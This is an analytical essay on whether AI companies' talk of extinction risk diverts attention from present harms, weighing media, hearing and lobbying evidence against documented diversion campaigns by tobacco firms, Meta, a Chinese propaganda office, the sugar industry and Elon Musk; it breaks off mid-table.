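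AI safety and AI ethics may compete less than their sizes suggest, because the two fields contain largely different people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg, 2025) found 83.1 percent homophily, the tendency of links to form within a group. A new safety researcher therefore seldom means one fewer ethics researcher, though both may apply to the same foundation or for the same university post. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that work on ethics and bias is far more prominent in academic research than in corporate research. Such work would therefore be affected more by a change in priorities at universities and foundations than by one at OpenAI. Grunewald's grant figures end in 2023, and paper counts are a poor substitute for newer figures because papers appear long after the work is funded.

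### More coverage, but less than there might have been

The accusation is that present harms would have received more attention if fewer people had talked about extinction. No count can show this directly, because counts record only what happened.

Suppose a newspaper ran 100 stories about AI in 2022, 40 of them about present harms. In 2023, with ChatGPT in wide use, it ran 300, including 90 on present harms and 60 on extinction. A defender of the companies could say that coverage of present harms more than doubled, and a critic could reply that its share of AI stories fell from 40 percent to 30 percent. Both would be right, but neither comparison shows whether talk of extinction distracted anyone from present harms.

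To tell whether talk of extinction reduced a newspaper's coverage of present harms, researchers would need to know what it would have printed without the extinction stories. Suppose it printed 90 stories on present harms. Without the extinction stories, its reporters might have had more time and written 110, in which case talk of extinction reduced that coverage by 20 stories. Or fear of extinction might have persuaded the editor to hire two more technology reporters, and without it there would have been only 70. The newspaper's archive can't show which is true, because it would be the same in both cases.

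Whether the share of ethics papers rose or fell also depends on the total it is measured against. In Silva's data, ethics papers grew slightly faster than research as a whole, so their share of all papers rose. But their share of ethics and safety papers combined fell from about nine in ten to just under half. Which share is more relevant depends on whether ethics papers compete for an audience with safety papers or with all other research.

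Distraction may have slowed the growth of interest in copyright in Grunewald's search data. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after existential risk became news, more than for any other topic in the review. But the statistical model suggests that each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk lowered interest in copyright by about 0.3. If that is right, people looked up copyright more than before, but less than they would have otherwise. Unlicensed use of creative work is one of the harms that critics such as Luccioni thought the companies wanted people to forget.

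The estimate is fragile because it assumes that nothing outside the model pushed the two topics in opposite directions, and a lawsuit or a product launch could easily have done so. A better test would need something that changed how much people talked about extinction for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers use big, unrelated events in this way to study how some news crowds out other news.

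## How could attention shift without anyone planning it?

Talk of extinction could have taken some coverage away from present harms without the companies wanting it to. Reporters, officials, funders and critics have ordinary reasons to pass on what AI companies say, and together they can give a subject far more attention than a company could buy. Researchers who study the industry's influence on policy agree that companies shape the debate, but they mostly find companies promoting ideas other than extinction: that AI will bring great benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that regulation would hold back innovation or help China.

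### From company to headline

A reporter covering a new AI model needs someone who understands it, and most people who understand it work for the company that built it. Outsiders know less because companies keep details to themselves. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, cites a European researcher who said that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. The reporter therefore quotes the company, or someone who has just left it, and tends to describe the model in the company's terms. An editor puts the most striking quotation in the headline, and other outlets follow. This can draw coverage away from harms such as wrongful arrests without anyone planning it.

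*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) gives an example unrelated to extinction. When Meta released its Llama language models as "open-source", several news outlets repeated the label, although people disputed whether the models qualified. The label matters because the EU's AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules. The reporters presumably weren't trying to reduce Meta's legal duties and were just repeating the company's own description of its product.

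Dramatic claims gain the most from this process. Suppose a chief executive spends 55 minutes of an interview on products and five minutes answering a question about extinction. The headline will probably be about extinction. A researcher counting headlines would conclude that the executive had promoted the topic heavily, even though the interviewer raised it.

Companies also court the press on purpose, by paying for sponsored articles and hosting events with news organisations. Experts in seven of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews named influence over the media as an important channel. However, a current and a former congressional staffer pointed out that some outlets are very hostile to technology companies.

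### Who gets to testify

Officials depend on companies for similar reasons. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance look for experts, and in AI the dominant companies supply the expertise while having an interest in the outcome. Social habits also bring officials closer to companies. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that an elected official who refuses to meet a lobbyist seems to be snubbing them, and another said that officials like to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Companies also have more lobbyists, with industry hiring 85 percent of those who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

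*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examined what happens once witnesses arrive at a hearing. A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings called "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, which produced 15 hours of testimony. Altman testified at the first, in May 2023.

Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses. The appendix labels eight as technology industry, three as partly industry and two as formerly industry. The other eight were academics, media executives, heads of media trade groups and a state official. The industry's share is 38 percent counting only the first group and 62 percent counting all three. Leach's description of the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" from the industry doesn't fit either figure very well. The larger count also includes Yoshua Bengio,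 who had signed the letter asking the industry to pause. Only Altman and Amodei represented the companies that critics usually accuse of diversion.

Leach read the testimony for ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators accepted. Three dominated:

- **AI will bring enormous benefits.** Altman hoped that AI would one day help to cure cancer, and said that current systems could not. At the next hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that qualification.
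- **Nobody can stop AI.** William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia said that the genie was already out of the bottle. Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen."
- **America must stay ahead of its rivals.** Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven approach to regulation.

Leach thinks senators took these ideas from industry, but the order of the hearings makes this less certain. Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing, and Dally did not testify until the third. Senator Chris Coons also worried at the first hearing about AI that would reinforce the values of the Chinese Communist Party, before Gupta spoke at the fifth. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere or already believed them. Leach cites the historian Fred Turner, who found that by the end of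 the 1990s a utopian view of the internet had spread from its early enthusiasts to Congress. A company that says what senators already think will find them receptive, even without a strategy.

Extinction is not among the three themes, which counts against the accusation. If the companies had kept senators away from present harms mainly by frightening them about the end of the world, one would expect that idea to dominate. The theme of inevitability even works against people who fear extinction, since it makes their best-known proposal, a pause, look pointless. The senators also devoted two of the six hearings to journalism and election deepfakes.

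But witnesses and senators did discuss catastrophe. Altman told the first hearing that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, and at the second Blumenthal said superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Leach looked for shared assumptions about technological progress and the public interest, and did not measure how much time each subject took. The senators could have spent a good deal of time on extinction without it becoming one of these assumptions.

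A critic could also reply that promises divert attention, just as threats do. Leach argues that if senators expect AI to cure cancer, they start to see scams against older people and pollution near data centres as acceptable trade-offs. If so, present harms lost attention to AI's promised benefits, and the accusation is wrong to blame talk of threats.

### What companies steer officials toward

Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in January and February 2024. None of the interviewees then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often.

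| Channel of influence | Example from the interviews | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Running workshops for officials on which harms matter | 15 |
| Advocacy | Private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academia | Funding university research | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding details of training data | 9 |
| Status | Presenting engineers as the real experts | 7 |
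| Influence over the media | Paying for sponsored articles | 7 |

The experts described companies arguing that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or that officials had to choose between safety and innovation. In an example very close to diversion, one AI ethics researcher said that companies concentrate discussion on text and image generation, so policing, military and surveillance uses get less scrutiny. When someone raises those uses, the researcher said, the companies deny any involvement in them.

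None of the paper's examples of agenda-setting involves talk of extinction. The closest are voluntary company policies on dangerous capabilities, which some experts thought were setting the agenda for regulation. Another expert described executives who oppose regulation assuring officials that the people who really build AI are not afraid of it, which is the opposite of what companies are accused of doing.

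These counts show how many interviews mentioned a channel as important, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The interviewer had shown the experts a list of possible channels, so they did not have to think of agenda-setting themselves. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei was also a fellow at RAND, a think tank with grants from a funder that worries about existential risk, and might have been slow to treat such worry as industry influence.

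Harsher critics of the industry report something similar. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 249 instances of corporate influence in 100 articles about the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common kind was control of the narrative, mainly through claims that regulation stifles innovation or amounts to red tape. Extinction was not the main theme, even though the British summit's discussion of risks was mostly about catastrophe. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, likewise describes a campaign to make regulation look hostile to innovation and AI's current course look inevitable.

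Yew and Judge come closer to the accusation, because they examine how companies use "AI safety" against oversight. They use the term broadly, for open models, tests of what a model can do and techniques for making it behave as intended. In their best example, companies present their tests as rigorous enough to reveal when a model becomes dangerous, so a voluntary promise to act on the results looks adequate. The companies also call the science of testing new, so a binding law looks premature. In 2024 Amodei told California's legislators that the immaturity of this science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". When governments and universities work on improving the tests, they make the voluntary system more credible.

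Yew and Judge also argue that techniques in which AI systems supervise each other draw regulators' attention to the safety of models' behavior and away from a present harm, the low pay of workers who label data and test outputs. They are describing the effects of these techniques, and they accept that the techniques may also make AI safer. They prefer the word "framing" to "pretext" because whether an argument is a pretext can depend on the speaker's motives.

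The same tactic has worked with present harms. Yew and Judge cite Rodrigo Ochigame, who argued in 2019 that technology companies had responded to the previous year's scandals by talking about bias and fairness and proposing to address them through voluntary principles and technical adjustments. Police, for example, could adopt "unbiased" facial recognition instead of giving it up. If Ochigame is right, the companies benefit from any problem they can offer to solve themselves, including both discrimination and human extinction.

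### Paying for the question

Organisations other than companies also pay to bring existential risk to Washington's attention. Politico's October 2023 article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the foundation's money. It paid the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, trains people with technical expertise and helps them find one- or two-year government placements.

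Three senators working on AI legislation with the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. An Open Philanthropy employee sat on Anthropic's board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president.

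Deborah Raji feared that the network would draw lawmakers' attention away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought that Congress would consider AI only once before losing interest. If he was right, any time Congress spent on the risk of extinction would be very hard to make up. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected to the arrangement itself, saying that fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest.

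Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and that it also funded people who did not share its concerns. Its spokesman, Mike Levine, called the idea that money motivated the foundation or its grantees "misguided". Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks.

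That last assurance fits poorly with a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said the foundation valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Fortune (2023) described the foundation's influence as covert, though Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

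The reporting leaves little doubt that the foundation wanted Washington to take existential risk more seriously. It had funded work on the subject for years before ChatGPT appeared, and would presumably have done so even if AI had caused no discrimination. This suggests that its purpose was to promote that topic, and that any loss of attention to other harms was incidental. The critics Politico quoted also spoke mainly about what they feared Congress would neglect, not about bills it had already dropped.

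A funder can shift a debate without changing anyone's mind by paying people who already agree with it to work in Senate offices. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies likewise support academics whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs". These people all say what they believe, but funders determine which of them officials hear most often.

### Critics who repeat the sales pitch

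Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and presents them as threats instead of promises. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the term with the writer Cory Doctorow's complaint that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray", meaning advertising that people supposedly can't resist. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats the company's pitch to advertisers.

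Warnings of an AI takeover can do the same for AI companies. So can complaints about present harms, for example when a critic assumes that a new product really can replace every office worker. Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is* reports Vinsel's 2024 complaint that academics who denounce the harms of technology often study fashionable new inventions that hardly anyone uses yet, instead of the technologies hurting people now. So attention can drift away from present harms even among the people who care most about them.

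The term "criti-hype" applies only if the company's claim is inflated. In 2023, a prediction of anything like the Hugging Face break-in would have sounded like criti-hype to many people. The accusation of diversion can also become criti-hype if it credits a few executives with the power to take over public debate with a 22-word statement.

### Does benefiting from something explain it?

People can benefit from a shift in attention without having planned it. Several of the AI industry's best-known critics gained Twitter followers during the wave of extinction coverage, and nobody supposes that they started the panic to find an audience. Critics often argue that companies must be talking about extinction because it helps them, but the benefit alone doesn't show that this is their motive.

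Researchers who study regulation face the same problem. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match an industry's wishes without the industry having captured the regulator. They also found that, in 2,664 public comments on AI policy, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length. This result shows why it helps to check theories such as the one that companies gain power over regulators by submitting more technical information than anyone else.

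Explaining something by its useful effects is called functional explanation. Biologists do it all the time. They can say that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flying easier, since natural selection links the benefit to the bones: birds with lighter skeletons left more descendants. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that social scientists often explain behaviour by its benefits without offering anything to do the work of natural selection. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) he set out five conditions for a genuine functional explanation. Applied to the AI companies, they are:

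1. Talk of extinction reduces attention to present harms.
2. This reduction benefits the companies.
3. The people talking about extinction do not intend it.
4. The companies do not recognise that their talk has this effect.
5. The reduction in attention feeds back through the companies and keeps the talk going.

Elster complained that people tend to establish the first two conditions and assume the fifth. In the AI case even the first is in doubt, because the evidence shows no general fall in attention to present harms. The second is plausible, but it doesn't establish the fifth.

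The third and fourth conditions separate functional explanation from deliberate diversion. If executives plan a diversion, the benefit explains their behaviour because they intend it. The fourth condition has become harder to meet since 2023, because critics have repeatedly and publicly told the companies what effect they think the talk has.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued against Elster that people can have good reason to accept a functional explanation before they know the mechanism, as naturalists could see that animals' features suited their surroundings before Darwin explained why. But they do need evidence of a regular pattern in which the behaviour appears whenever it would be useful. For AI, companies would have to talk about extinction when they most need protection from scrutiny and drop the subject when they don't. A few well-timed statements are not enough to establish such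 a pattern, and Meta's stance against speculative warnings does not fit it.

### Repeating what works

A weaker claim avoids Elster's objection because it includes a mechanism. Executives say many things about AI, and audiences reward some of them more than others. Suppose a chief executive gives a speech about extinction and gets an invitation from a senator and a call from an investor, then gives a speech about licensing training data and gets a letter from a publisher's lawyer. The executive will probably give the first speech again. The press office will notice which lines reporters print, and the company will send out the spokespeople who get good coverage. Investors also affect which executives get heard, because a company that can't raise money can't afford to train the most powerful models, and people then stop asking its executives for their opinions.

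After a few years of this, an industry can have a set of talking points that suits it very well, even though nobody designed the set. Elster accepted that a similar process might operate among firms in a competitive market, where those that happen to follow profitable rules grow and the rest shrink, whether or not anyone understands why the rules are profitable.

This mechanism would also help explain why Leach, and Birhane and colleagues, found other themes to be more common than extinction. Talk of extinction may get lawmakers to listen to an executive, but it also gives them a reason to restrict the company. Promises of cures and warnings about China give them reasons not to, so a company that repeats whatever works with lawmakers would come to rely on those themes.

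Even if talk of extinction persists because it benefits companies, the benefit may not come from diverting attention. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated this distinction with a toy that sorts balls through a series of smaller and smaller holes. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they all happen to be green. The toy selects green balls, but only because they are small. Talk of extinction may likewise survive because it brings invitations and investment, while any loss of attention to deepfakes is a side effect. In that case, executives would keep talking about extinction even if newspapers wrote about deepfakes every day.

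To show that companies keep talking about extinction because it diverts attention, a critic would need to find, for example, a company that noticed questions about copyright dying down after its chief executive discussed extinction, and then had him discuss it more. News coverage alone would not reveal this, but internal emails or documents like those from OpenAI's lobbying might.

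## What has documented diversion looked like in other cases?

Tobacco companies, Facebook's parent company Meta and a local government in China all tried to divert public attention. The evidence comes mainly from internal papers and emails, which provide a standard for judging the accusation against the AI companies. People often cite two more cases, the sugar industry's payments to Harvard nutritionists and Elon Musk's hyperloop, but the evidence for both is weaker than commonly thought.

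### Tobacco and the other suspects

In December 1953, executives of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York because research on smoking and disease might lead the government to act. They decided to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. Kayser-Bril treats this as the model for how twentieth-century companies defended harmful products, but he thinks AI companies are doing something "radically new" by shifting attention to a different danger.

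Soon after the Plaza meeting, the tobacco industry set up a research organisation, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay for scientific work. According to Tobacco in Australia, a reference work from the charity Cancer Council Victoria, the industry used such bodies to keep "distraction" research in the public eye, including work on air pollution and on "sick buildings", where poor indoor air makes people ill. The industry also turned to research on stress, which helped it argue in court that smoking did not cause heart disease or cancer.

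Research funded by the tobacco industry drew attention from cigarettes to other possible causes of disease, and it could do this even when its findings were correct. Air pollution does damage lungs, so an honest scientist could take the industry's money, publish a sound paper on pollution and still help to sell cigarettes.

The companies' purpose became known through their own files. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) drew on documents from Brown and Williamson and British American Tobacco, some from an anonymous source and others from Congress or a former company officer. The documents showed that industry lawyers had helped choose which scientific projects to fund, in sharp contrast to what the industry had told the public about its review process. Lawyers have little reason to pick medical studies unless they expect to use the results in lawsuits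 or politics. In 1998, 45 years after the Plaza meeting, a settlement with the State of Minnesota forced six companies to release millions more pages. The European Environment Agency points out that nobody has this kind of insight into most other industries.

Companies were shifting attention to other dangers long before AI, so "radically new" is too strong. Kayser-Bril's article gives an earlier example, the hyperloop of 2013, but leaves out tobacco. That omission is a little surprising because he thanks Robert Proctor, a historian who has written at length about the tobacco files, for help, though a short newsletter article has little room for exceptions.

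He is right that one part would be new. If AI companies talk about extinction to hide present harms, they are drawing attention from one danger of their product to a much bigger danger of the same product. None of the other cases in this section works like that. Cigarette makers pointed to smog, buildings and stress, not to a greater danger from cigarettes. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophic risk, always played it down. A company that talked up a bigger danger would risk being regulated for it, which is a reason to ask for good evidence before believing that any company did this.

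The two tactics would also affect the public differently. Smog is an alternative explanation for a smoker's tumour, so a juror who blames smog has a reason not to blame cigarettes. The risk that a future AI system causes extinction doesn't explain or excuse a wrongful arrest caused by biased facial recognition, so talk of extinction could only take up time and space that would otherwise have gone to the arrest.

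### Meta's campaign against TikTok

In March 2022 the Washington Post reported that Meta was paying Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to turn the American public against TikTok, which is owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. The story, reprinted in the Philadelphia Inquirer as *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022), drew on the firm's internal emails. In a February email, a director at the firm wrote of wanting to spread the message that Meta was "the current punching bag" but TikTok was "the real threat".

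Another employee was more explicit, offering a "bonus point" to anyone who could fit the stories into a broader message that "the current bills/proposals" were not where state attorneys general or members of Congress should be focused. This is very direct evidence of diversion, because the writer identified both the officials whose attention the firm wanted to move and the subject it wanted them to leave alone. Someone who was only worried about children on TikTok would be unlikely to write this, so the email has a high likelihood ratio.

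Targeted Victory carried out the plan through local news. It kept a shared document called "Bad TikTok Clips", with links to stories about dangerous trends among teenagers, and encouraged operatives around the country to promote them. One trend was "devious licks", in which students vandalised school property. The firm pushed stories about it in four states and Washington, D.C., although an investigation by the podcast company Gimlet found that the rumours had first spread on Facebook. The firm also promoted reports of a "Slap a Teacher" challenge that did not exist on TikTok. On 12 March 2022 the Denver Post printed a letter that the firm had helped to arrange, in which a "concerned" new parent supported the Colorado attorney general's decision to join an investigation of TikTok.

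In the same months the firm was placing letters and opinion pieces that praised Facebook, without mentioning its own part in them.

Even here, diversion was probably a secondary purpose. The word "bonus" suggests an extra benefit, and Meta had a strong commercial reason to attack TikTok. Its own researchers had found that teenagers were spending two to three times as long on TikTok as on Instagram. Meta would probably still have paid for the campaign if no lawmaker had been working on a bill about the company, but nobody at the firm would have suggested the message about bills.

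The quoted emails also came from consultants, and they don't show who at Meta, if anyone, approved the message about bills. Meta did not disown the campaign. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that every platform, including TikTok, should face scrutiny that matches its growing success. Targeted Victory said only that it was proud of its work for Meta.

The emails also do not show that the plan worked. In September 2021, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who would later chair the "Oversight of AI" hearings, cited dangerous behaviour on TikTok when he called on its executives to testify. But the "devious licks" trend was already national news, and he may never have seen anything the firm placed. The story gives no example of a lawmaker who lost interest in Meta.

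Facebook had done similar things before. Associated Press (2022) reported that Facebook hired a public relations firm in 2011 to try to plant stories attacking Google's privacy practices. In 2018 it used another firm, Definers, to research its critics, including the billionaire George Soros. Facebook's head of communications took the blame and left.

These campaigns make it easier to believe that a technology company would try to divert attention from its own problems. But Meta ran them, and its president of global affairs warned in 2023 against letting speculative AI risks crowd out more immediate ones. When Meta wanted to divert officials' attention, it pointed to a competitor and did not suggest that its own products might be catastrophically dangerous.

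### Posts that changed the subject

The most thorough study of deliberate diversion concerns the Chinese government, which people had long suspected of hiring up to two million people to post on social media while posing as ordinary citizens. Critics called them the "50 cent party" because the state supposedly paid them half a yuan per post. Most journalists and scholars thought the hired posters argued with the government's critics.

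*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analyzes emails from 2013 and 2014 that an anonymous blogger had published from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in southeastern China. Workers had sent the office copies of their posts to get credit, so the researchers knew which posts were fabricated. They extracted 43,757 posts from 2,341 emails. More than 99 percent came from government agencies, including the tax and sports bureaus, and the researchers found no sign that anyone earned the rumored 50 cents a post.

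The researchers sorted the leaked posts by content into five categories, leaving out irrelevant ones. Two Chinese-speaking coders agreed on 93 percent of a test set. The researchers then coded a random sample of 200 leaked posts by hand and found none that taunted foreign countries or argued about a controversial issue. If even 5 percent of the leaked posts had done so, the chance of finding none among 200 would have been less than one in 25,000. The researchers used a statistical program to estimate, from the hand-coded sample, the share of each category among all 43,757 posts.

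King and colleagues then looked for similar accounts elsewhere. In 100 randomly chosen counties, they found accounts with ten or fewer followers that interacted with the county government's page. The table compares posts from the leak and from those counties with 128 posts by people whom other users had publicly accused of belonging to the 50 cent party.

| Type of post | Accused users | Leaked posts | Suspected accounts in 100 counties |
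|---|---|---|---|
| Taunting foreign countries | 29% | Almost none | 4% |
| Argument or criticism | 36% | Almost none | 4% |
| Praise or suggestions without argument | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Factual reporting | 8% | Very few | 18% |
| Cheerleading | 5% | 80% | 64% |

Cheerleading means posting slogans, patriotic messages such as "I love China", and tributes to heroes. The real posters hardly ever defended the government against its critics and wrote about other subjects instead.

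The researchers also messaged suspected posters, without saying that they were researchers, and asked in flattering terms whether they had experience of guiding public opinion. Among those who replied, 59 percent of suspected posters said yes, as did 57 percent of the posters known from the leak, but only 19 percent of users with no apparent link to the government. The similar rates for suspected and known posters support the method for finding the accounts, although only 6.5 percent of the people contacted replied.

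King and colleagues estimated that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million posts a year. They calculated a rate per internet user in Zhanggong district and applied it to the surrounding province, then to the whole country. This estimate is less certain than the findings about the posts' content because it depends on the rate being about the same elsewhere.

The best evidence that the office meant to divert attention is how it responded to particular events. After riots in Shanshan, in distant Xinjiang, the office sent an email at 5:30 p.m. that highlighted three popular posts about Xinjiang and called the events terrorism. By 8 p.m. it was reporting to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". Its staff therefore knew what people were discussing when they posted about unrelated subjects.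 Another burst, of 3,500 posts on various subjects, followed an explosion at a railway station in Urumqi.

These two bursts account for only about a tenth of the leaked posts. The largest burst, of more than 18,000 posts, came at the Qingming festival, when Chinese families honour their dead, and praised veterans and martyrs. A propaganda office might well do that on such a day without wanting to hide anything. King and colleagues reply that Qingming has historically been a focus for protest and that officials had orders to be especially vigilant then. They may be right, but a burst on a holiday is much weaker evidence of diversion than one a few hours after a riot.

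The instructions do not use the word "distract". Officials told posters to promote unity "through positive publicity" and to "actively guide public opinion during emergency events", meaning events that might bring crowds together. King and colleagues say they inferred that the purpose was distraction, and they consider other interpretations, including that bored propaganda workers were just doing their usual job. They also could not measure how much the posts distracted anyone.

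The inference gained support in 2016, when the Global Times, a ruling-party newspaper, responded to an early draft of the study. Its editorial summarised the findings without disputing them and defended "public opinion guidance" as a way to stop contentious issues from spreading online.

The Chinese government could assign tax officials to write posts, and it could delete what it disliked, so diversion was only one of its tools. A company such as OpenAI can't order newspapers to change the subject, so it depends on reporters finding its chosen topic interesting.

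The study also shows how people who infer motives from outside can be partly wrong. Chinese users who accused others of belonging to the 50 cent party were mostly pointing at people who argued, while the real posters were writing slogans. The accusers correctly suspected that the government was fabricating posts, but they were wrong about how it did so and probably about who was involved. They could not have learned either by reading posts more carefully.

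### Harvard, sugar and fat

In 2016 Cristin Kearns and two other researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, published documents from the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade group. Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research* reported that the group had initiated and paid for two reviews by Harvard nutritionists, examined drafts and set a clear objective of protecting sugar's reputation. The New England Journal of Medicine published the reviews in 1967 without disclosing the group's funding. Some readers saw the documents as proof that the industry had shifted the blame for heart disease from sugar to fat.

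Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, disputed the story in Science in 2018. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Researchers Challenge Claims That Sugar Industry Shifted Blame to Fat* summarises their argument. Before the sugar industry paid for the reviews, the Harvard group had finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had funded that study and disliked the result. The sugar industry heard about the study and then paid the same scientists to review the literature and develop their ideas. The historians also point out that journals did not require authors to disclose such funding at the time.

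The sugar industry paid people who already agreed with it. By then, the American Heart Association had also told Americans to limit saturated fat, and few experts blamed sugar for heart disease. Johns and Oppenheimer found "no 'smoking gun'" and no "sugar conspiracy".

Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, replied that the Harvard scientists had applied a double standard by judging evidence against sugar too strictly. They also denied concluding that the review had changed the course of nutrition policy, and said they had concluded only that the industry might have a long history of influence. Johns and Oppenheimer answered by quoting the California researchers' comments to journalists, including the claim that the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". The published papers were more cautious than the interviews,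 but the version in the interviews became famous.

The two sides disagree less about the industry's purpose than about what its money achieved. Neither side denies that the foundation paid for the review, and the objective that Scientific American reported supports the charge that the foundation wanted to protect sugar. But Johns and Oppenheimer pointed out that nothing in the documents shows that the review would have been different without the payment. The sugar case is therefore decent evidence that the industry tried to divert attention, but poor evidence that it succeeded. Kearns and colleagues also cite a project from the 1970s whose early results strengthened the case against sugar. The foundation stopped funding it and did not disclose the data. This was hiding evidence rather than diverting attention, but it makes the industry's other motives harder to trust.

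The historians also objected more broadly to relying on one industry's archive. Letters from a sugar trade group make the sugar industry's funding look important and leave out the dairy industry's funding, which supported much of the research on fat. A leak from one AI company could mislead in the same way. It might include a grant to a researcher who warns about extinction, and a reader could easily miss that the researcher had held that view for ten years and that several foundations had also funded the work.

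### What Musk told his biographer

Kayser-Bril writes that Musk "successfully hyped the hyperloop" to stop California's plans for a high-speed train. In August 2013 Musk had published a paper proposing to carry passengers between Los Angeles and San Francisco in capsules traveling at up to 700 miles an hour through nearly airless tubes. The best-known version of the accusation comes from Paris Marx, a critic of the technology industry. Marx wrote in Time in 2022 that Musk had admitted to his biographer, Ashlee Vance, that the hyperloop was all about getting legislators to cancel the train.

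Jalopnik's *Did Musk Propose Hyperloop to Stop California High-Speed Rail?* reproduces the passage from Vance's book. It consists of four claims:

1. It seemed that Musk had made the proposal just to get the public and legislators to rethink the train.
2. Musk did not actually intend to build a hyperloop.
3. It was more that he wanted to show people that there were more creative ideas for solving problems.
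4. With any luck, the state would cancel the train.

Vance then adds, "Musk said as much to me", referring to emails and phone calls before the announcement. It isn't clear whether this covers all four claims or only the last. In the one sentence that Vance quotes, Musk wrote that he might fund or advise a hyperloop project later but could not take his eye off SpaceX or Tesla for now. That supports the second claim and has no bearing on the others.

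Marx quotes the passage again in Disconnect's *The Hyperloop was always a scam*, but replaces the third claim, the only one that gives Musk a more generous motive, with an ellipsis. Marx does include an earlier line in which Vance says the idea came from Musk's "hatred" of the rail plan. That line helps Marx's case because it links the proposal directly to the train.

Vance rejected Marx's reading when Jalopnik called him in 2022, describing it as "vaguely accurate but a disingenuous take on the situation" and saying that Musk had been reacting to an underwhelming rail plan. Marx replied that Vance was contradicting his own book. But Vance was partly denying a different accusation, that Musk wanted to kill public transport so that people would keep buying cars. Someone could hope that California would cancel this train without wanting to end public transport.

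Other accounts leave the motive open. Discover's *Elon Musk's Hyperloop* reported that Musk wanted to interest others in developing the idea, and several start-ups tried. Fortune's *Is Elon Musk's Hyperloop Fatally Flawed?* (2015) noted that Musk was openly hostile to the rail project and attacked it in the first substantive paragraphs of his paper.

That last detail makes the hyperloop a poor example of diversion. Diversion draws attention away from a harm, but Musk used his paper to direct readers' attention to the train and urge them to reject it. Legislators would have to think about the project to cancel it. If Musk knew that his cheaper alternative would never work, he still misled people by offering them a false choice. His remarks to Vance suggest that he disliked the train, hoped the state would drop it and had no plans to build a replacement himself.

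There is even less evidence that any diversion succeeded. The mathematician and transit blogger Alon Levy told Fortune that he thought the hyperloop was reducing support for the train among technology enthusiasts in Silicon Valley, but this was an impression rather than a poll finding. Vance thought the rail project had undermined itself without Musk's involvement.

### What the proven cases have in common

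The three better-documented diversions share four features. The organisers wanted people to stop thinking about a particular subject, their purpose appeared in internal records, they paid for or ordered the work, and they tied it to events. The table adds the sugar and hyperloop cases for comparison.

| Case | Subject to avoid | Record of purpose | Money or orders | Link to events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
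| Tobacco | Disease caused by smoking | Internal files, including lawyers' selection of research | Industry grants | New findings on smoking, then lawsuits |
| Meta and TikTok | Bills and proposals affecting Meta | Consultants' emails | Contract with Targeted Victory | Local scares and an investigation of TikTok |
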